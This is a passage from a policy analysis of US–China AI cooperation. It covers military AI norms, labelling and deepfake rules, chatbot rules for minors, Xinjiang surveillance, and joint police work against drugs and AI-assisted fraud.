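Defenders of statements such as Lima's can reply that a rule may affect military doctrine and purchases even if foreigners cannot check whether it is followed. Officers train for years on the assumption that certain orders are lawful and others are not. Engineers design weapons to meet written requirements, and a requirement for human approval affects the screens, radio links and crew numbers. Removing that requirement later may be possible, but it would take effort.

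The 1995 protocol on blinding lasers, part of the convention under which governments are now discussing autonomous weapons, is a good precedent for an agreement without inspectors. The Pentagon cancelled a rifle-mounted laser shortly before governments adopted the protocol, and China, which had been marketing a laser weapon that could blind people, later joined. Armies have not blinded each other's soldiers with lasers on any large scale since. The 1972 treaty banning biological weapons has no inspectors either, but the Soviet Union secretly ran an enormous biological weapons programme after joining it.

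Military AI is harder to restrict than blinding lasers in some important respects. Blinding lasers were of limited use, and blinded soldiers would have been obvious evidence of a violation. Faster targeting could decide a battle, and the damage to a target wouldn't show whether a human had approved the strike. The principle of human control over nuclear weapons has better prospects because leaders give up little by accepting it. A norm against rushed approvals would require commanders to give up speed, which they value.

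Showing that a norm has had an effect requires evidence that armed forces did something they would not otherwise have done. This is difficult to show for the United States and the Lima statement on human control of nuclear weapons, because the 2022 US nuclear policy already kept a human "in the loop" for decisions to use them. Congress included a similar principle in a defence law in December 2024, after the presidents met in Lima, but lawmakers had been working on that law for months before the meeting, so the statement may not have influenced it.

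Evidence from China would be more informative, because its armed forces publish less and outsiders know less about their starting point. A new regulation or officers' textbook that repeated the Lima principle and explained how it applies to warning software would be a good sign. Better evidence would be purchasing documents that required systems to show a minimum amount of information on screen before an officer could approve a strike. The strongest evidence would be a sacrifice, such as cancelling a system because it left the operator too little time, or accepting slower results in an exercise to keep a proper check.

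Washington could ask for some of this without demanding an inspection. In September, its delegate in Geneva proposed "voluntary exchanges among states" on how they apply the laws of war to autonomous weapons, as a confidence-building measure. This is close to Wang and Zhu's suggestion that the two governments be more open about their positions on military AI. A useful start would be to exchange papers on how much time an officer should get to check a machine's target list. Each government could compare the other's answer with what it saw in exercises, and could also learn something from a refusal to answer.

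## Whether social governance is common ground

Wang and Zhu argue that AI causes the same social problems in both countries, so officials can compare their responses. The countries do share some problems, such as fake videos and children's use of chatbots. But the Chinese term "social governance" also covers policing and control of speech, where the two governments often disagree about what the problem is.

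### What the term covers

Social governance (*shehui zhili*) is the Chinese Communist Party's term for managing social problems and public order. Party leaders adopted it in 2013 in place of "social management", partly to suggest that residents and companies would share the work with officials. Much of that work is mundane. Many cities divide their neighbourhoods into grids of a few hundred households, and a worker in each grid reports problems such as broken street lights and noise disputes. The worker may also tell the police about new tenants or monitor residents who have grievances against the local government.

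Xi's report to the Party congress in October 2022 put social governance in the chapter on national security and social stability. The reasoning is that small grievances can grow into unrest, so officials should find and settle them early. Control of speech follows from this, because a rumour about a failing bank can bring a crowd into the street. Chinese police can detain people for spreading rumours that disturb public order. Concern for privacy and fairness follows from the same reasoning, because people have grievances when someone steals their data or an algorithm overcharges them.

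No American term covers everything that "social governance" covers in Chinese usage. A US official would divide it between consumer protection, civil rights and law enforcement, and the First Amendment would bar officials from regulating much of the speech involved. Two delegations could therefore agree to discuss social governance but have different subjects in mind. Wang and Zhu's list, which runs from privacy to terrorism and political stability, follows the Chinese usage.

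The table gives the main rules on six topics that Chinese scholars have proposed or that both countries now regulate.

| Topic | China in 2026 | United States in 2026 | Shared aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelling | Mandatory labels since September 2025 | No general federal duty; a California law for large providers | Let people tell what AI has made |
| Deepfakes | Services must prompt users to get consent before altering a person's face or voice | Take It Down Act for intimate images; state laws for some other uses | Protect people from harmful imitations |
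| Privacy | A general law on personal information since 2021 | State laws, and federal laws for particular sectors | Limit what companies do with personal data |
| Discrimination | Generative AI providers must take steps to prevent it | General civil rights laws | Stop software from treating people unfairly |
| Minors and human-like chatbots | Rules on minors online since 2024, and on human-like AI services since July 2026 | A federal law on the data of children under 13; state laws on chatbots | Protect children and vulnerable adults |
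| Jobs | General labour law | General labour law | Help workers adapt |

### Labels and deepfakes

China has the more complete rules on labelling. The Cyberspace Administration of China's *Measures for Identifying Synthetic Content Generated by Artificial Intelligence* (2025) require AI-generated content to carry a visible label saying that AI made it and a hidden label in the file's metadata. According to Inside Privacy's *China releases new labeling requirements for AI-generated content* (2025), the regulator released a mandatory national standard for the labels on the same day.

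China's labelling rules apply to more than the company that runs the AI model. If a service lets people download a video, the downloaded file must include the visible label. App stores must ask developers whether they offer generative AI and check their labelling materials, as Loeb & Loeb's *China's AI labeling measures and mandatory national standards take effect September 1* (2025) explains. The rules also ban tampering with labels. Caixin Global's *China enforces AI content labeling rules to curb misuse* (2025) lists DeepSeek, SenseTime and the video platform Douyin among the companies that have taken steps to comply. Text copied from Zhipu AI's chatbot Qingyan now carries a disclaimer.

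The United States has no general federal rule of this kind. A California law due to take effect in August 2026 will require large providers to put hidden marks in AI-generated images, video and audio and to offer a free detection tool. The law may not last, because an executive order Trump signed in December 2025 set up a task force to challenge state AI laws. Many American companies also use a voluntary industry standard called C2PA, which attaches a signed record of a file's origin.

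If someone in Ohio records a Chinese AI video from a phone screen, crops out the visible label and posts the result, the new file also lacks the hidden label, because a screen recording does not copy metadata. Engineers in both countries have to deal with this problem, and they could share test results on which marks survive without agreeing on what content to allow. They could also make each country's hidden labels readable on the other's platforms, as Dong proposed.

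The best-known deepfake case in China involved Lei Jun, the head of the phone and car maker Xiaomi. Videos featured an imitation of his voice complaining about traffic jams and holiday schedules and shouting vulgar insults. They drew more than 120 million views, according to Geopolitechs' *China's new rule requiring tech companies to label AI-generated content*. Lei told the 2025 session of China's legislature that AI imitation of faces and voices had become a major area of illegal activity.

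The US Take It Down Act, which Trump signed in May 2025, would not have helped Lei because the videos were not intimate. The act makes it a crime to knowingly publish intimate images of a person without consent, including AI-made ones, and since May 2026 platforms have had to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request. American courts might also protect some videos like Lei's as parody. In August 2025, a federal judge struck down a California law against deceptive election deepfakes because it violated freedom of speech.

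Officials therefore have most to discuss on intimate images shared without consent, which neither government defends. They could arrange for platforms to share digital fingerprints of known images, so that a picture removed from an American site does not reappear on a Chinese one. They could also name a contact for victims whose images are on a platform in the other country. China bans all pornography, so its officials would want these images removed even if the person had consented, but that difference wouldn't prevent their removal.

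### Privacy and discrimination

Both countries restrict how companies use face recognition. Since June 2025, Chinese companies may not make it the only way to prove identity if another method would work. Illinois has required written consent for face scans since 2008. Regulators could compare how such rules work in practice, for instance whether residents of a housing estate with a face-scanning gate know they can ask for a key card.

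The subject is much harder when data crosses a border. Since April 2025, a US Justice Department rule has restricted transfers to China of large collections of sensitive data, such as genomes and precise locations, because Washington thinks Beijing could use them for spying or blackmail. China has its own security reviews for data leaving the country. Gu saw an opening in 2024 when the Chinese regulator relaxed some of these controls, but the American rule has since added new restrictions. Chinese privacy law also gives government agencies broad freedom to collect what they say they need, so officials comparing the two systems would learn more about how businesses handle personal data than about how the police do.

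The two countries have less in common on discrimination than when Wang and Zhu wrote. Chinese rules in force since August 2023 require providers of generative AI to prevent discrimination on grounds including ethnicity, belief, sex, age and health. American civil rights laws apply to decisions made with software like any others, but the federal government now enforces them differently. Under Biden, if a bank's model wasn't given applicants' race but rejected most people from certain postcodes, officials could treat the resulting racial disparity as evidence of discrimination even if nobody intended it. In April 2025, Trump told agencies to give such cases low priority.

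Sun and Zhang suggested that the two sides discuss how to keep discrimination out of AI during development and training. The two sides could still do this at a technical level, by comparing ways to measure whether a system makes more mistakes with some groups than with others. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has set some precedent by testing the accuracy of face-recognition software from Chinese companies. The US government later blacklisted some of those companies over surveillance.

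### Children, chatbots and jobs

China's rules on human-like AI services took effect on 15 July 2026. They deal with chatbots that behave like a friend or a partner. Regulators had published a draft in December 2025, under which a service would have to:

- tell users that they are talking to a machine
- suggest a break after two hours of continuous use
- have a person take over if a user talks about suicide
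- get a guardian's consent before offering emotional companionship to a minor

A California law in force since January 2026 is very similar. Companies that run companion chatbots must have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts. If they know that a user is a minor, they must also remind the user at least every three hours to take a break and that the chatbot is not human.

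Nobody knows whether two hours is better than three, or whether reminders work at all. Regulators could compare how many users stop after a reminder, how often staff have to step in, and how many of the alarms are false. This is probably the easiest of the six topics to discuss, because two governments with very different politics have separately arrived at nearly the same rules. However, the Chinese draft also banned chatbots from producing content that endangers national security or spreads rumours that disturb social order, which would be awkward for American officials.

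The White House has been at least as keen to promote AI for children as to restrict it. At a summit there in March 2026, Melania Trump pitched humanoid robots as personal educators for children at home, while saying that children's safety must come first, according to CBS News' *Melania Trump pitches robots as potential educators for American schoolchildren* (2026). American companies also face pressure from the courts. Hours after she spoke, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube liable for products that led to harmful and addictive behaviour by young users.

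AI's effect on jobs is a shared problem. Gu cites an International Monetary Fund estimate that AI could affect 40 percent of jobs worldwide and about 60 percent in advanced economies, where roughly half of the affected workers might benefit. Neither country has a general national law on layoffs caused by AI. Large American employers usually have to give 60 days' notice of a mass layoff, whatever the reason. In December 2025, Beijing's labour authorities published a model case in which arbitrators ruled that a company could not lawfully dismiss a worker just because AI had taken over the job.

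Sun and Zhang want the two governments to discuss unemployment and retraining. Officials could usefully exchange figures on which occupations are shrinking and which retraining courses lead to work. It is hard to see what else they would agree on, because each government wants its companies to adopt AI quickly and neither would slow down to protect the other's workers.

### The paired UN resolutions

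The best evidence that the two governments agree on civilian principles is a pair of UN General Assembly resolutions from 2024, both adopted without a vote. The United States led the first, in March, on "safe, secure, and trustworthy" AI for sustainable development, and China was one of more than 120 co-sponsors. China led the second, in July, with American support. According to Project Syndicate, it concentrated on helping developing countries pursue AI in a "non-discriminatory" environment.

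Each government supported a resolution that the other had drafted, and parts of the two resolutions directly concern the topics above. The American resolution encourages tools such as watermarks and labels, and calls on states not to use AI systems that cannot comply with international human rights law. The Chinese resolution asks governments to help poorer countries with training and technology.

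Both texts were easier to accept because they leave out military uses and, like other General Assembly resolutions, are not binding. Neither requires any country to give a set amount to poorer ones.

The United States probably would not support the same texts today. The Trump administration does not appear to have repudiated either one, but in March 2025 an American diplomat told the General Assembly that the United States rejected the UN's 2030 Agenda for Sustainable Development, the programme that the words "sustainable development" in the American resolution's title refer to. In February 2026, the United States and Paraguay cast the only votes against appointing the members of a new UN scientific panel on AI. The resolutions therefore show what Beijing and the Biden administration could agree on. Negotiators could reuse the passage on watermarks in a bilateral text, where Trump's objection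 to global rules would not apply.

### Surveillance in Xinjiang

The word "governance" can make very different uses of AI look alike. In Xinjiang, a region in north-west China where most Uyghurs live, police have used a system called the Integrated Joint Operations Platform to combine data about residents and pick out people to investigate. Human Rights Watch reverse-engineered the police's app in 2019 and found that the grounds for suspicion included using too much electricity and often avoiding the front door. The UN human rights office concluded in 2022 that China's detention of Uyghurs and other mostly Muslim groups in the region might amount to crimes against humanity.

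The United States has imposed sanctions over this. In October 2019, the Commerce Department put 28 Chinese companies and public bodies on a trade blacklist, and in July 2020 the Treasury sanctioned Xinjiang's police authority. In December 2021, the Treasury banned Americans from investing in SenseTime, saying the company had developed software that could identify Uyghurs by their faces. SenseTime denied the allegations.

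SenseTime is also on Caixin Global's list of companies carrying out the labelling rules. The Ministry of Public Security, which runs the police, was one of the four agencies that issued those rules, according to *China released new measures for labelling AI-generated and synthetic content* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025). American officials who came to learn about good practice in labelling could end up discussing the work of a company under US sanctions with the police.

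If the meeting ended with a statement welcoming an exchange of good practice in social governance, Chinese state media could present it as approval of the whole system. A third country that wanted to buy the same cameras and software could also cite it. This is a serious objection because one vague phrase would be enough for them to do so, even if the Americans approved of nothing in Xinjiang.

Beijing answers that Xinjiang is an internal matter and that its measures there have prevented terrorism. Its 2024 Shanghai Declaration asserts the right of all countries to develop "based on their own national conditions", as Project Syndicate quotes it, and its Global AI Governance Initiative opposes using AI to interfere in another country's affairs. On this view, the two sides can hold an exchange without approving of each other's practices. American police also use face recognition, and Chinese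 officials could hear how they use it without endorsing the practice.

The sovereignty argument justifies talking, since governments often compare rules with states whose policing they condemn. It is a much weaker justification for a joint text that praises what either side does. China also supported a UN resolution that uses international human rights law as a standard for AI systems, which makes it harder to claim that such systems are a purely domestic matter.

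A second reply is that officials can discuss labels without discussing policing. This is mostly right, because testing whether a watermark survives compression has nothing to do with policing Uyghurs. The hidden label is harder to separate from policing. Chinese rules require it to include the name or code of the service and a number for the piece of content, and Chinese services generally have to know who their users are. A company could match the number to an account, so a label meant to warn viewers about fake videos could also help police find a student who made a satirical one. This worry is reasonable because Beijing presents the rules as a measure against misinformation. Wong, in *China mandates labels for all AI-generated content in fresh push against fraud*, describes them as deepening government oversight.

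The two governments could avoid most of this by agreeing on a label that records only that a file is AI-generated and which tool generated it. Lucero makes a similar distinction in Project Syndicate, advising Washington not to try to harmonise its misinformation policies with China's. Face recognition is harder to separate from policing. Software that makes fewer mistakes with Uyghur faces is fairer for unlocking phones, but it also makes police checkpoints more effective.

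### Easy topics that are not on the agenda

Most of these topics look easy because little is at stake between the two governments. A California law on chatbots protects teenagers there whatever China does, and a retraining scheme in Wuhan can succeed or fail regardless of US policy. Regulators might learn from each other, but diplomats have no concessions to trade, and leaders would have little reason to keep such talks going when relations got worse.

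Labels and intimate deepfakes concern both governments because content made in one country is seen in the other. Each government would gain if the other's companies marked their videos in a way its own platforms could read, and doing so would take little effort. Wang and Zhu's argument about shared interests is strongest here and weakest on personal data, where each government sees the other as one of the main threats.

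None of the six topics appears on the official agenda for 2026, as far as the public record shows. In July, Asia Times (2026) expected the September summit to focus on the risks of frontier models and the protection of intellectual property. *Exclusive-US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue* (Chen, 2026) cited two sources who said the first round would deal with AI safety risks. Bessent's list in November did not include labels, privacy, children or jobs, and neither did Xi's remarks on AI in Shenzhen, as Xinhua reported them.

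American specialists have not pushed for these topics either. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* lists questions the two sides should settle for the talks to go well, such as who takes part, how to handle open-source models, and whether China should have access to American ones. Experts who spoke to VOA for *US, China plan AI incident channel* did not expect the governments to discuss comprehensive AI governance.

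The September agreement to discuss AI's "risks and benefits" is broad enough to include labelling if either government asks for it, but the right people would have to attend. The Cyberspace Administration of China led the work on the labelling rules. It was a supporting agency in the Chinese delegation to Geneva in 2024, according to Geopolitechs, but is not publicly known to have joined the talks that Bessent and He Lifeng run. The United States has no federal regulator for labels, so it would probably have to send engineers from NIST, who can test watermarks but cannot require companies to use them.

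## Whether cooperation against crime works, and what AI adds

Wang and Zhu's proposal for joint action against crime is easier to test than most of the others, because American and Chinese police have worked together on drug cases for more than twenty years. China suspended most of this cooperation in 2022 over Taiwan, but in 2026 the two sides carried out their first joint operation against online fraud. Neither government has presented any of the main joint cases as a success against AI-enabled crime.

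### From suspension to joint raids

In 2002, the two governments set up a channel for exchanging drug intelligence. It held its 11th meeting in February 2026, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. make fresh headway in counternarcotics cooperation* (2026). Much of the work happens between meetings. Global Times' *Chinese social media account reveals details of China-US anti-drug cooperation* reports that China's narcotics commission gave the United States more than 400 leads on fentanyl purchases in 2017. In 2019, China placed all fentanyl-type drugs under legal control as a class, and traffickers increasingly sold the ingredients instead.

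On 5 August 2022, three days after Nancy Pelosi arrived in Taiwan, Beijing announced eight countermeasures. It cancelled three sets of military talks (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *The Ministry of Foreign Affairs Announces Countermeasures*, 2022) and suspended cooperation on returning illegal immigrants, legal assistance in criminal cases, transnational crime, drugs and climate change (CGTN, 2022).

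Working-level exchanges of intelligence and evidence may have continued during the suspension. A social media account linked to Chinese state television claimed in 2026 that they had never completely ceased, according to Global Times. A Wuhan case that began when the US Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) sent China a tip in 2023 offers some support for this. However, Xinhua's *Chinese court sentences men in case solved through China-U.S. counternarcotics cooperation* (2026) doesn't give the month, so the tip may have arrived after the suspension ended.

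Biden and Xi agreed in November 2023 to resume counter-narcotics work. To get police cooperation back, the United States removed the Chinese police ministry's Institute of Forensic Science from a trade blacklist. The Commerce Department had listed the institute in 2020 over human rights abuses in Xinjiang, and Beijing had complained that it could hardly help with drug cases while Washington was sanctioning a laboratory that tests drugs. A new working group met in Beijing in January 2024, and that September China imposed controls on three fentanyl ingredients.

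Trump applied pressure before offering concessions. He imposed tariffs on Chinese goods over fentanyl in early 2025, then halved them to 10 percent after meeting Xi in South Korea that October. Chen and Slodkowski (2025) reported in *FBI chief visited China to talk fentanyl, law enforcement, sources say* that FBI Director Kash Patel flew to Beijing about a week after the meeting. China then restricted exports of 13 fentanyl ingredients to the United States, Mexico and Canada, and added three more in May 2026.

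*Under Patel, FBI forges unprecedented law enforcement ties with China, Russia* (Winter, 2026) reports that by August 2026 officers were travelling between the two countries in both directions to work on cases. Wu Xinbo of Fudan University thought the cooperation was less new than Patel suggested. He told Global Times that it had widened from drugs and illegal migration to online fraud and crimes against children, and had moved from exchanging intelligence to limited joint operations (*“前所未有”！涉及中国，FBI局长最新表态*, 2026; roughly, "'Unprecedented'! The FBI director's latest remarks on China").

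### What the joint cases achieved

Xi said in Shenzhen in November 2026 that work on drugs, repatriation and online fraud "has yielded positive results", Global Times reports. This claim is much better supported than Bessent's account of the military agreement from the same meeting, because American officials have also described some of the results.

The best-documented drug case concerns a synthetic opioid. The DEA presented the case to Chinese officials at the February 2026 meeting in Colorado, and police made simultaneous arrests in both countries in early April. Both governments announced the case on the same day in May, and the US Justice Department thanked China's Ministry of Public Security by name. The main fraud case is the raid on nine scam centres in Dubai. The IRS's *Coordinated takedown of scam centers leads to at least 276 arrests* (2026) credits the raid to "unprecedented cooperation"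 between the FBI, the Dubai police and the Chinese ministry. The table adds three cases known mainly from Chinese announcements, including one described in ECNS's *China, U.S. jointly crack transnational criminal case* (2026).

| Case | How it worked | Result | Main public source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic opioid, April 2026 | DEA shared the case; both sides made arrests at the same time | Two Chinese and three Americans arrested | Both governments |
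| Dubai scam centres, April 2026 | Dubai police led; the FBI and Chinese ministry cooperated | At least 276 arrests | Both governments |
| New psychoactive drugs, arrest in February 2026 | Joint investigation from 2024; American leads to a suspect in Tianjin | One arrest in China and one in Georgia, US | Chinese ministry |
| Ingredients for synthetic cannabinoids, August 2026 | The FBI named two suspects; China linked them to a case it already had | 21 arrests in China, after two in the United States | Chinese ministry |
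| Chemical trafficking from Wuhan, sentences in August 2026 | DEA tip in 2023 | Father and son jailed for six years and five and a half | Chinese court and ministry |

In all four drug cases, the two countries shared information but did not transfer suspects. Police in each country made arrests on their own soil, and each country could prosecute under its own law. The two governments have no extradition treaty, according to Reuters' *China's top police chief and FBI director vow closer law enforcement cooperation* (2026), so this arrangement suits them. They still sometimes hand people over. In the first seven months of 2026, Washington returned two suspects, one accused of drug trafficking and one of kidnapping and murdering Chinese citizens abroad, and China returned an American wanted for violent crimes, according to Xinhua's *China-U.S. law enforcement cooperation yields tangible results*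 (2026).

In the Dubai case, a third country made nearly all the arrests. American prosecutors charged six people, including a Burmese manager and three Indonesians, with running or working for fraud "companies". Their press release describes help from Dubai, Thailand and Meta, the owner of Facebook, but doesn't explain what the Chinese police contributed. *China, U.S., UAE police jointly arrest 276 suspects in Dubai fraud crackdown* (Zhang, 2026) gives the Chinese ministry's account, which matches the American one on arrests and scam centres but is no more specific about who did what. Global Times reports that the FBI later gave larger figures of 300 arrests and $300 million in seized assets.

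Whether any of this reduces crime is much less certain. Il Foglio's *Patel's FBI announces that it has found two new allies* (2026) reports that Patel has linked action against Chinese chemical companies to the fall in American overdose deaths, and that many experts seriously doubt the connection. Those deaths had already fallen by about a quarter in 2024, before China restricted exports in November 2025, so the restrictions can't explain most of the decline, though earlier Chinese measures may have helped. Traffickers also adapt, and whenever China adds a chemical to its list of controlled precursors, a chemist can look for a substitute. The suspects in the cannabinoid case were dealing in chemicals that were not yet on the list.

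Fraud gangs move their offices in much the same way. Crackdowns in Southeast Asia have pushed some of them to the Middle East, Africa and Central America, according to Xinhua's *China, Madagascar launch first joint operation against telecom fraud* (2026). By September 2026, China had brought home more than 20,000 fraud suspects from Southeast Asia and elsewhere, so the 276 arrests in Dubai were a small part of the effort. Cooperation between Washington and Beijing has produced arrests and convictions, but the public figures don't show that it has reduced fentanyl or fraud.

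### What AI changes for criminals and police

A fraudster can now copy a voice from a short recording, such as a video on social media, and use it to ask a relative for money. Fraudsters can also use deepfake video against companies. In early 2024, a Hong Kong employee of the British engineering firm Arup sent criminals about $25 million after a video call with deepfakes of senior colleagues. Language models may matter more than fake voices or video, because they can write and translate messages for romance and investment scams. One worker can then keep up conversations with many more victims, including in languages the worker doesn't speak.

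The FBI counted losses from AI-related fraud separately for the first time in its report for 2025. PPC Land, a marketing news site, gives the total as $893 million across 22,364 complaints, about 4 percent of the nearly $21 billion in reported losses from all internet crime. Older adults lost $352 million of the AI-related total, according to AARP, an American organisation for people over 50.

The true share is probably higher, because a victim may never learn that AI generated a voice or message. The FBI said its AI figures might be too low, according to iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats*. Investment fraud accounted for $632 million of the AI-related losses, leaving at most $261 million for everything else, including calls from a supposed relative in trouble. Cloned family voices therefore do not yet seem to be the main problem.

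Fraud with no known use of AI is much larger. HSToday's *Cryptocurrency, AI and Cyber Scams Cost U.S. Almost $21 Billion in 2025* reports that the FBI received about 453,000 complaints of online fraud in 2025, with losses above $17.7 billion. It also reports that Americans over 60 reported losing about $7.7 billion to internet crime, 37 percent more than the year before. Investment schemes alone accounted for $8.6 billion in losses, according to the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3).

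China's published figures mostly describe police work. Its police solved 258,000 telecom fraud cases in 2025 and intercepted 3.6 billion fraudulent calls, but these figures don't show how much victims lost or how many of the callers used AI. One ring that allegedly targeted elderly people handled more than 6 billion yuan (about $888 million) in suspected funds, according to Xinhua's *Chinese police dismantle transnational fraud ring with 257 suspects detained* (2026). The FBI attributed almost the same amount to AI-related fraud across the United States in a year, although suspected funds are not the same as losses.

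Police can also use AI to follow cryptocurrency through thousands of transfers and flag wallets that probably belong to the same gang. It can find the same script in complaints from victims who don't know each other. It can also look for signs that a recording is synthetic, but phone calls compress sound, which may remove some of these signs, and a detector trained on one cloning tool may miss recordings made with another. A high detector score is a reason to investigate, but few courts would treat it as proof.

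Tracing money has the most obvious benefit, because police can sometimes reach a victim before the last payment. Since 2024, the FBI's Operation Level Up has warned almost 9,000 victims of cryptocurrency fraud and saved them an estimated $562 million, according to the IRS release. It is unclear from the release whether AI was involved. The two countries' police would each gain from the other's records when tracing money, since a gang may use the same wallets for its Chinese and American victims.

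Neither government mentioned AI in its account of the Dubai raid. The scams depended on false romance and fake investment sites, which worked before cloned voices existed. The raid therefore shows that the FBI and the Chinese police can act together against fraud, but not that they have shared any method for detecting or tracing AI-generated material. Wang and Zhu listed joint action against fraud and the sharing of such methods as separate proposals, and only joint action has a public record.

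### A cloned voice and a compound in Cambodia

Suppose a gang works from a walled compound in Cambodia. One of its workers clones a student's voice from 20 seconds of audio in a video and calls the student's grandfather in Tucson. Posing as the student, the worker says there has been a car accident and asks for bail money. The grandfather sends $15,000 through a cryptocurrency machine. A week later, the worker uses another cloned voice to call a woman in Changsha, who thinks she is helping her son and transfers 80,000 yuan to a stranger's bank account. The account holder converts the money into cryptocurrency, and both payments end up in the same wallet.

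The Tucson police can see the wallet but not the Chinese bank account, and the Changsha police, who can see the account, may not know about the grandfather. A useful first step is therefore for the Tucson police to send a short message with the wallet address, the phone numbers and the dates. They can send this as intelligence without using a treaty, and it could arrive within a day through the DEA's office in China or the FBI's attaché in Beijing.

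A prosecutor who wants evidence for a trial usually has to use a slower procedure. The United States and China signed an agreement on mutual legal assistance in criminal matters in 2000. Under it, the US Justice Department and China's Ministry of Justice send each other formal requests for records, searches and witness statements. Either country can refuse a request if the conduct would not be a crime under its own law, if the offence is political, or if helping would harm its security or public order. The agreement doesn't cover extradition.

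| Evidence | Who has it | How the other country gets it | Where it may stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wallet address and phone numbers | Police in Tucson and Changsha | A police tip | A court may later want the records in formal form |
| The gang's messages on an American app | The app's owner | A request under the 2000 agreement, then a US warrant | A US judge may find too little evidence for a warrant |
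| The Changsha bank account | A Chinese bank | A request under the 2000 agreement | Chinese law forbids the bank to hand over evidence without official approval |
| Records of who uploaded the voice clips | The company that runs the cloning service, if there is one | Depends on the company's country | There are no such records if the gang runs a downloaded model |
| Phones and computers in the compound | Cambodian police, after a raid | Separate requests to Cambodia | Cambodia may give the originals to only one country |
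| The suspects | Cambodian police | Extradition or deportation | Each person can be in only one country's custody |

AI adds one new kind of evidence, the records of the cloning service. They could connect the two victims more firmly than the wallet does, because they might show that the same user uploaded both voices. They matter less for proving the fraud itself, because the caller lied to get money, which is a crime in both countries however the caller faked the voice.

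Disputes are more likely over the suspects and the money. Cambodia has an extradition treaty with China but not with the United States. In October 2025, American prosecutors charged Chen Zhi, the chairman of Cambodia's Prince Group, over forced-labour scam compounds and moved to seize about $15 billion in bitcoin. Cambodia sent him to China in January 2026, while the United States held the bitcoin. A Chinese state cybersecurity agency had already accused Washington of obtaining it by hacking. If the two governments can't agree on who owns a gang's assets, the woman in Changsha may wait a long time for her 80,000 yuan, even if the police who traced it worked well together.

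Jiang Guoli, who heads criminal investigation at China's Ministry of Public Security, described similar obstacles in July 2026. He blamed differing laws, slow exchanges of information and poor coordination over arrests and repatriation, according to Hong Kong China News Agency's *國際打擊電信網絡詐騙聯盟在江蘇連雲港成立* (2026) (roughly, "International alliance against telecom and online fraud founded in Lianyungang"). China responded by founding an anti-fraud alliance that September. It has 46 founding members, and Xinhua's *China-initiated international alliance to combat telecom, cyber fraud established* (2026) names several, including Russia, Cambodia and Vietnam, but not the United States.

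### When the two countries mean different crimes

Cooperation is easier against fraud, which both countries define in much the same way, than against terrorism. American law requires an act that is violent or dangerous to human life and appears intended to coerce a population or a government. China's 2015 counter-terrorism law also covers "propositions", so it can apply to people for what they advocate.

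The two governments have also disagreed about which groups are terrorists. In 2002, the United States and the UN Security Council both listed the East Turkestan Islamic Movement, a Uyghur militant group that Beijing blames for attacks in China. In 2020, Washington removed the group from its Terrorist Exclusion List, which is used mainly in immigration cases, because US officials had seen no credible evidence for more than a decade that the group still existed. Beijing was furious, and the group remains on the UN list. If Chinese police asked the FBI to trace a Uyghur activist's payments to the group, American officials would probably suspect that the police were pursuing the activist for political reasons.

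Shared tools raise the same suspicion. Software that detects synthetic voices has little political use, but software that identifies speakers could help to catch the caller from the compound and could also identify someone who criticises the Communist Party on a recorded phone call. These are different products, though engineers may train them on some of the same recordings. A US law passed after the 1989 Tiananmen crackdown already suspends licences to export crime-control equipment to China, and the Commerce Department has added further controls over Xinjiang. American officials could share a list of wallets much more easily than a voice-matching system.

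Chinese police have also operated in the United States without permission, according to American prosecutors. In April 2023, prosecutors charged two men with running a secret police station in Manhattan for the Ministry of Public Security, which the FBI now thanks for its help. One of the men later pleaded guilty. Beijing says the people running such stations were volunteers who helped Chinese citizens with paperwork. On the day they charged the two men, prosecutors also charged 34 of the ministry's officers with using fake accounts to harass dissidents.

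The Italian newspaper Il Foglio warns that a constant flow of officers between the United States and China could make America's traditional partners more suspicious. It cites Italy's own cooperation with China as an example that ended badly. Italy had let Chinese officers patrol alongside its police, but stopped in 2022 after a human rights group reported unofficial Chinese police stations in Italian cities.

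The UN Convention against Cybercrime was meant to give countries a common procedure. The General Assembly adopted it without a vote in December 2024, and it opened for signature in Hanoi in October 2025. China signed it there. The United States had joined the consensus at the UN but warned that governments might use the treaty to repress people, and it did not sign in Hanoi. VietnamPlus' *Hanoi Convention puts Vietnam at forefront of cybercrime fight* reports that 75 countries had signed by May 2026 and that the treaty needed 40 ratifications to take effect. Sputnik Việt Nam's *95 quốc gia đã ký Công ước LHQ về tội phạm mạng* (2026) (roughly, "95 countries have signed the UN cybercrime convention") reports that a Russian official claimed 95 signatures in October 2026. That would be a large increase in five months, and Russia, which first proposed the treaty, has an interest in making it look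 popular.

The treaty gives reason for both hope and worry about police cooperation. Russia wanted it to cover "extremism", "subversion" and "discrediting the authorities", but the final list of crimes includes hacking and fraud, according to Meduza's *Russia asked the UN for a treaty against 'extremism'*. So governments with very different politics agreed on a list that left out the political crimes.

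However, countries can also use the convention to request electronic evidence of any "serious crime", meaning one with a maximum sentence of at least four years. Inciting subversion carries up to five years in China, so China could request evidence for that charge. A country can refuse if it has good reason to think the request is meant to punish someone for their political opinions, but some governments may not want to refuse Beijing. A UN meeting in January 2027 will also consider whether to negotiate an additional protocol. *The Much-Criticized UN Cybercrime Convention Could Get Worse* (Propp, 2026) describes this as another opening for Russia's "information control agenda".

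Washington and Beijing could avoid most of these problems by limiting their cooperation to named offences. An agreement could cover imitating a person's voice or face to obtain money, laundering the proceeds, and distributing images of child sexual abuse. For terrorism, it could name acts such as bombing a train, which a UN treaty on terrorist bombings already requires both countries to punish, and leave out membership of disputed groups. Each side could also require the other to use its evidence only in the case it was sent for.

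An agreement would have to name crimes by what someone did, because a criminal charge can be very broad. The court in Wuhan convicted the father and son of "illegal operations". That charge made sense for selling controlled chemicals, but Chinese courts have also used it against people who sold unapproved books. Naming the sale of drug ingredients instead of the charge would keep the booksellers out of the agreement.

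This reply works less well against dishonest requests. Chinese officials could accuse a dissident of ordinary fraud, and an FBI agent in San Diego might have no quick way to tell whether the evidence was real. Cooperation is safest when each side has its own victims or records of the crime, as in the compound in Cambodia, because each can then check the other's claims.

### Whether police work makes military talks easier

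Sun and Zhang hoped that adding AI to existing channels on drugs and crime would widen agreement and help bring about further cooperation. If they are right, the joint cases of 2026 should make it easier to discuss harder subjects, including military AI. The record since 2022 gives this idea only limited support.

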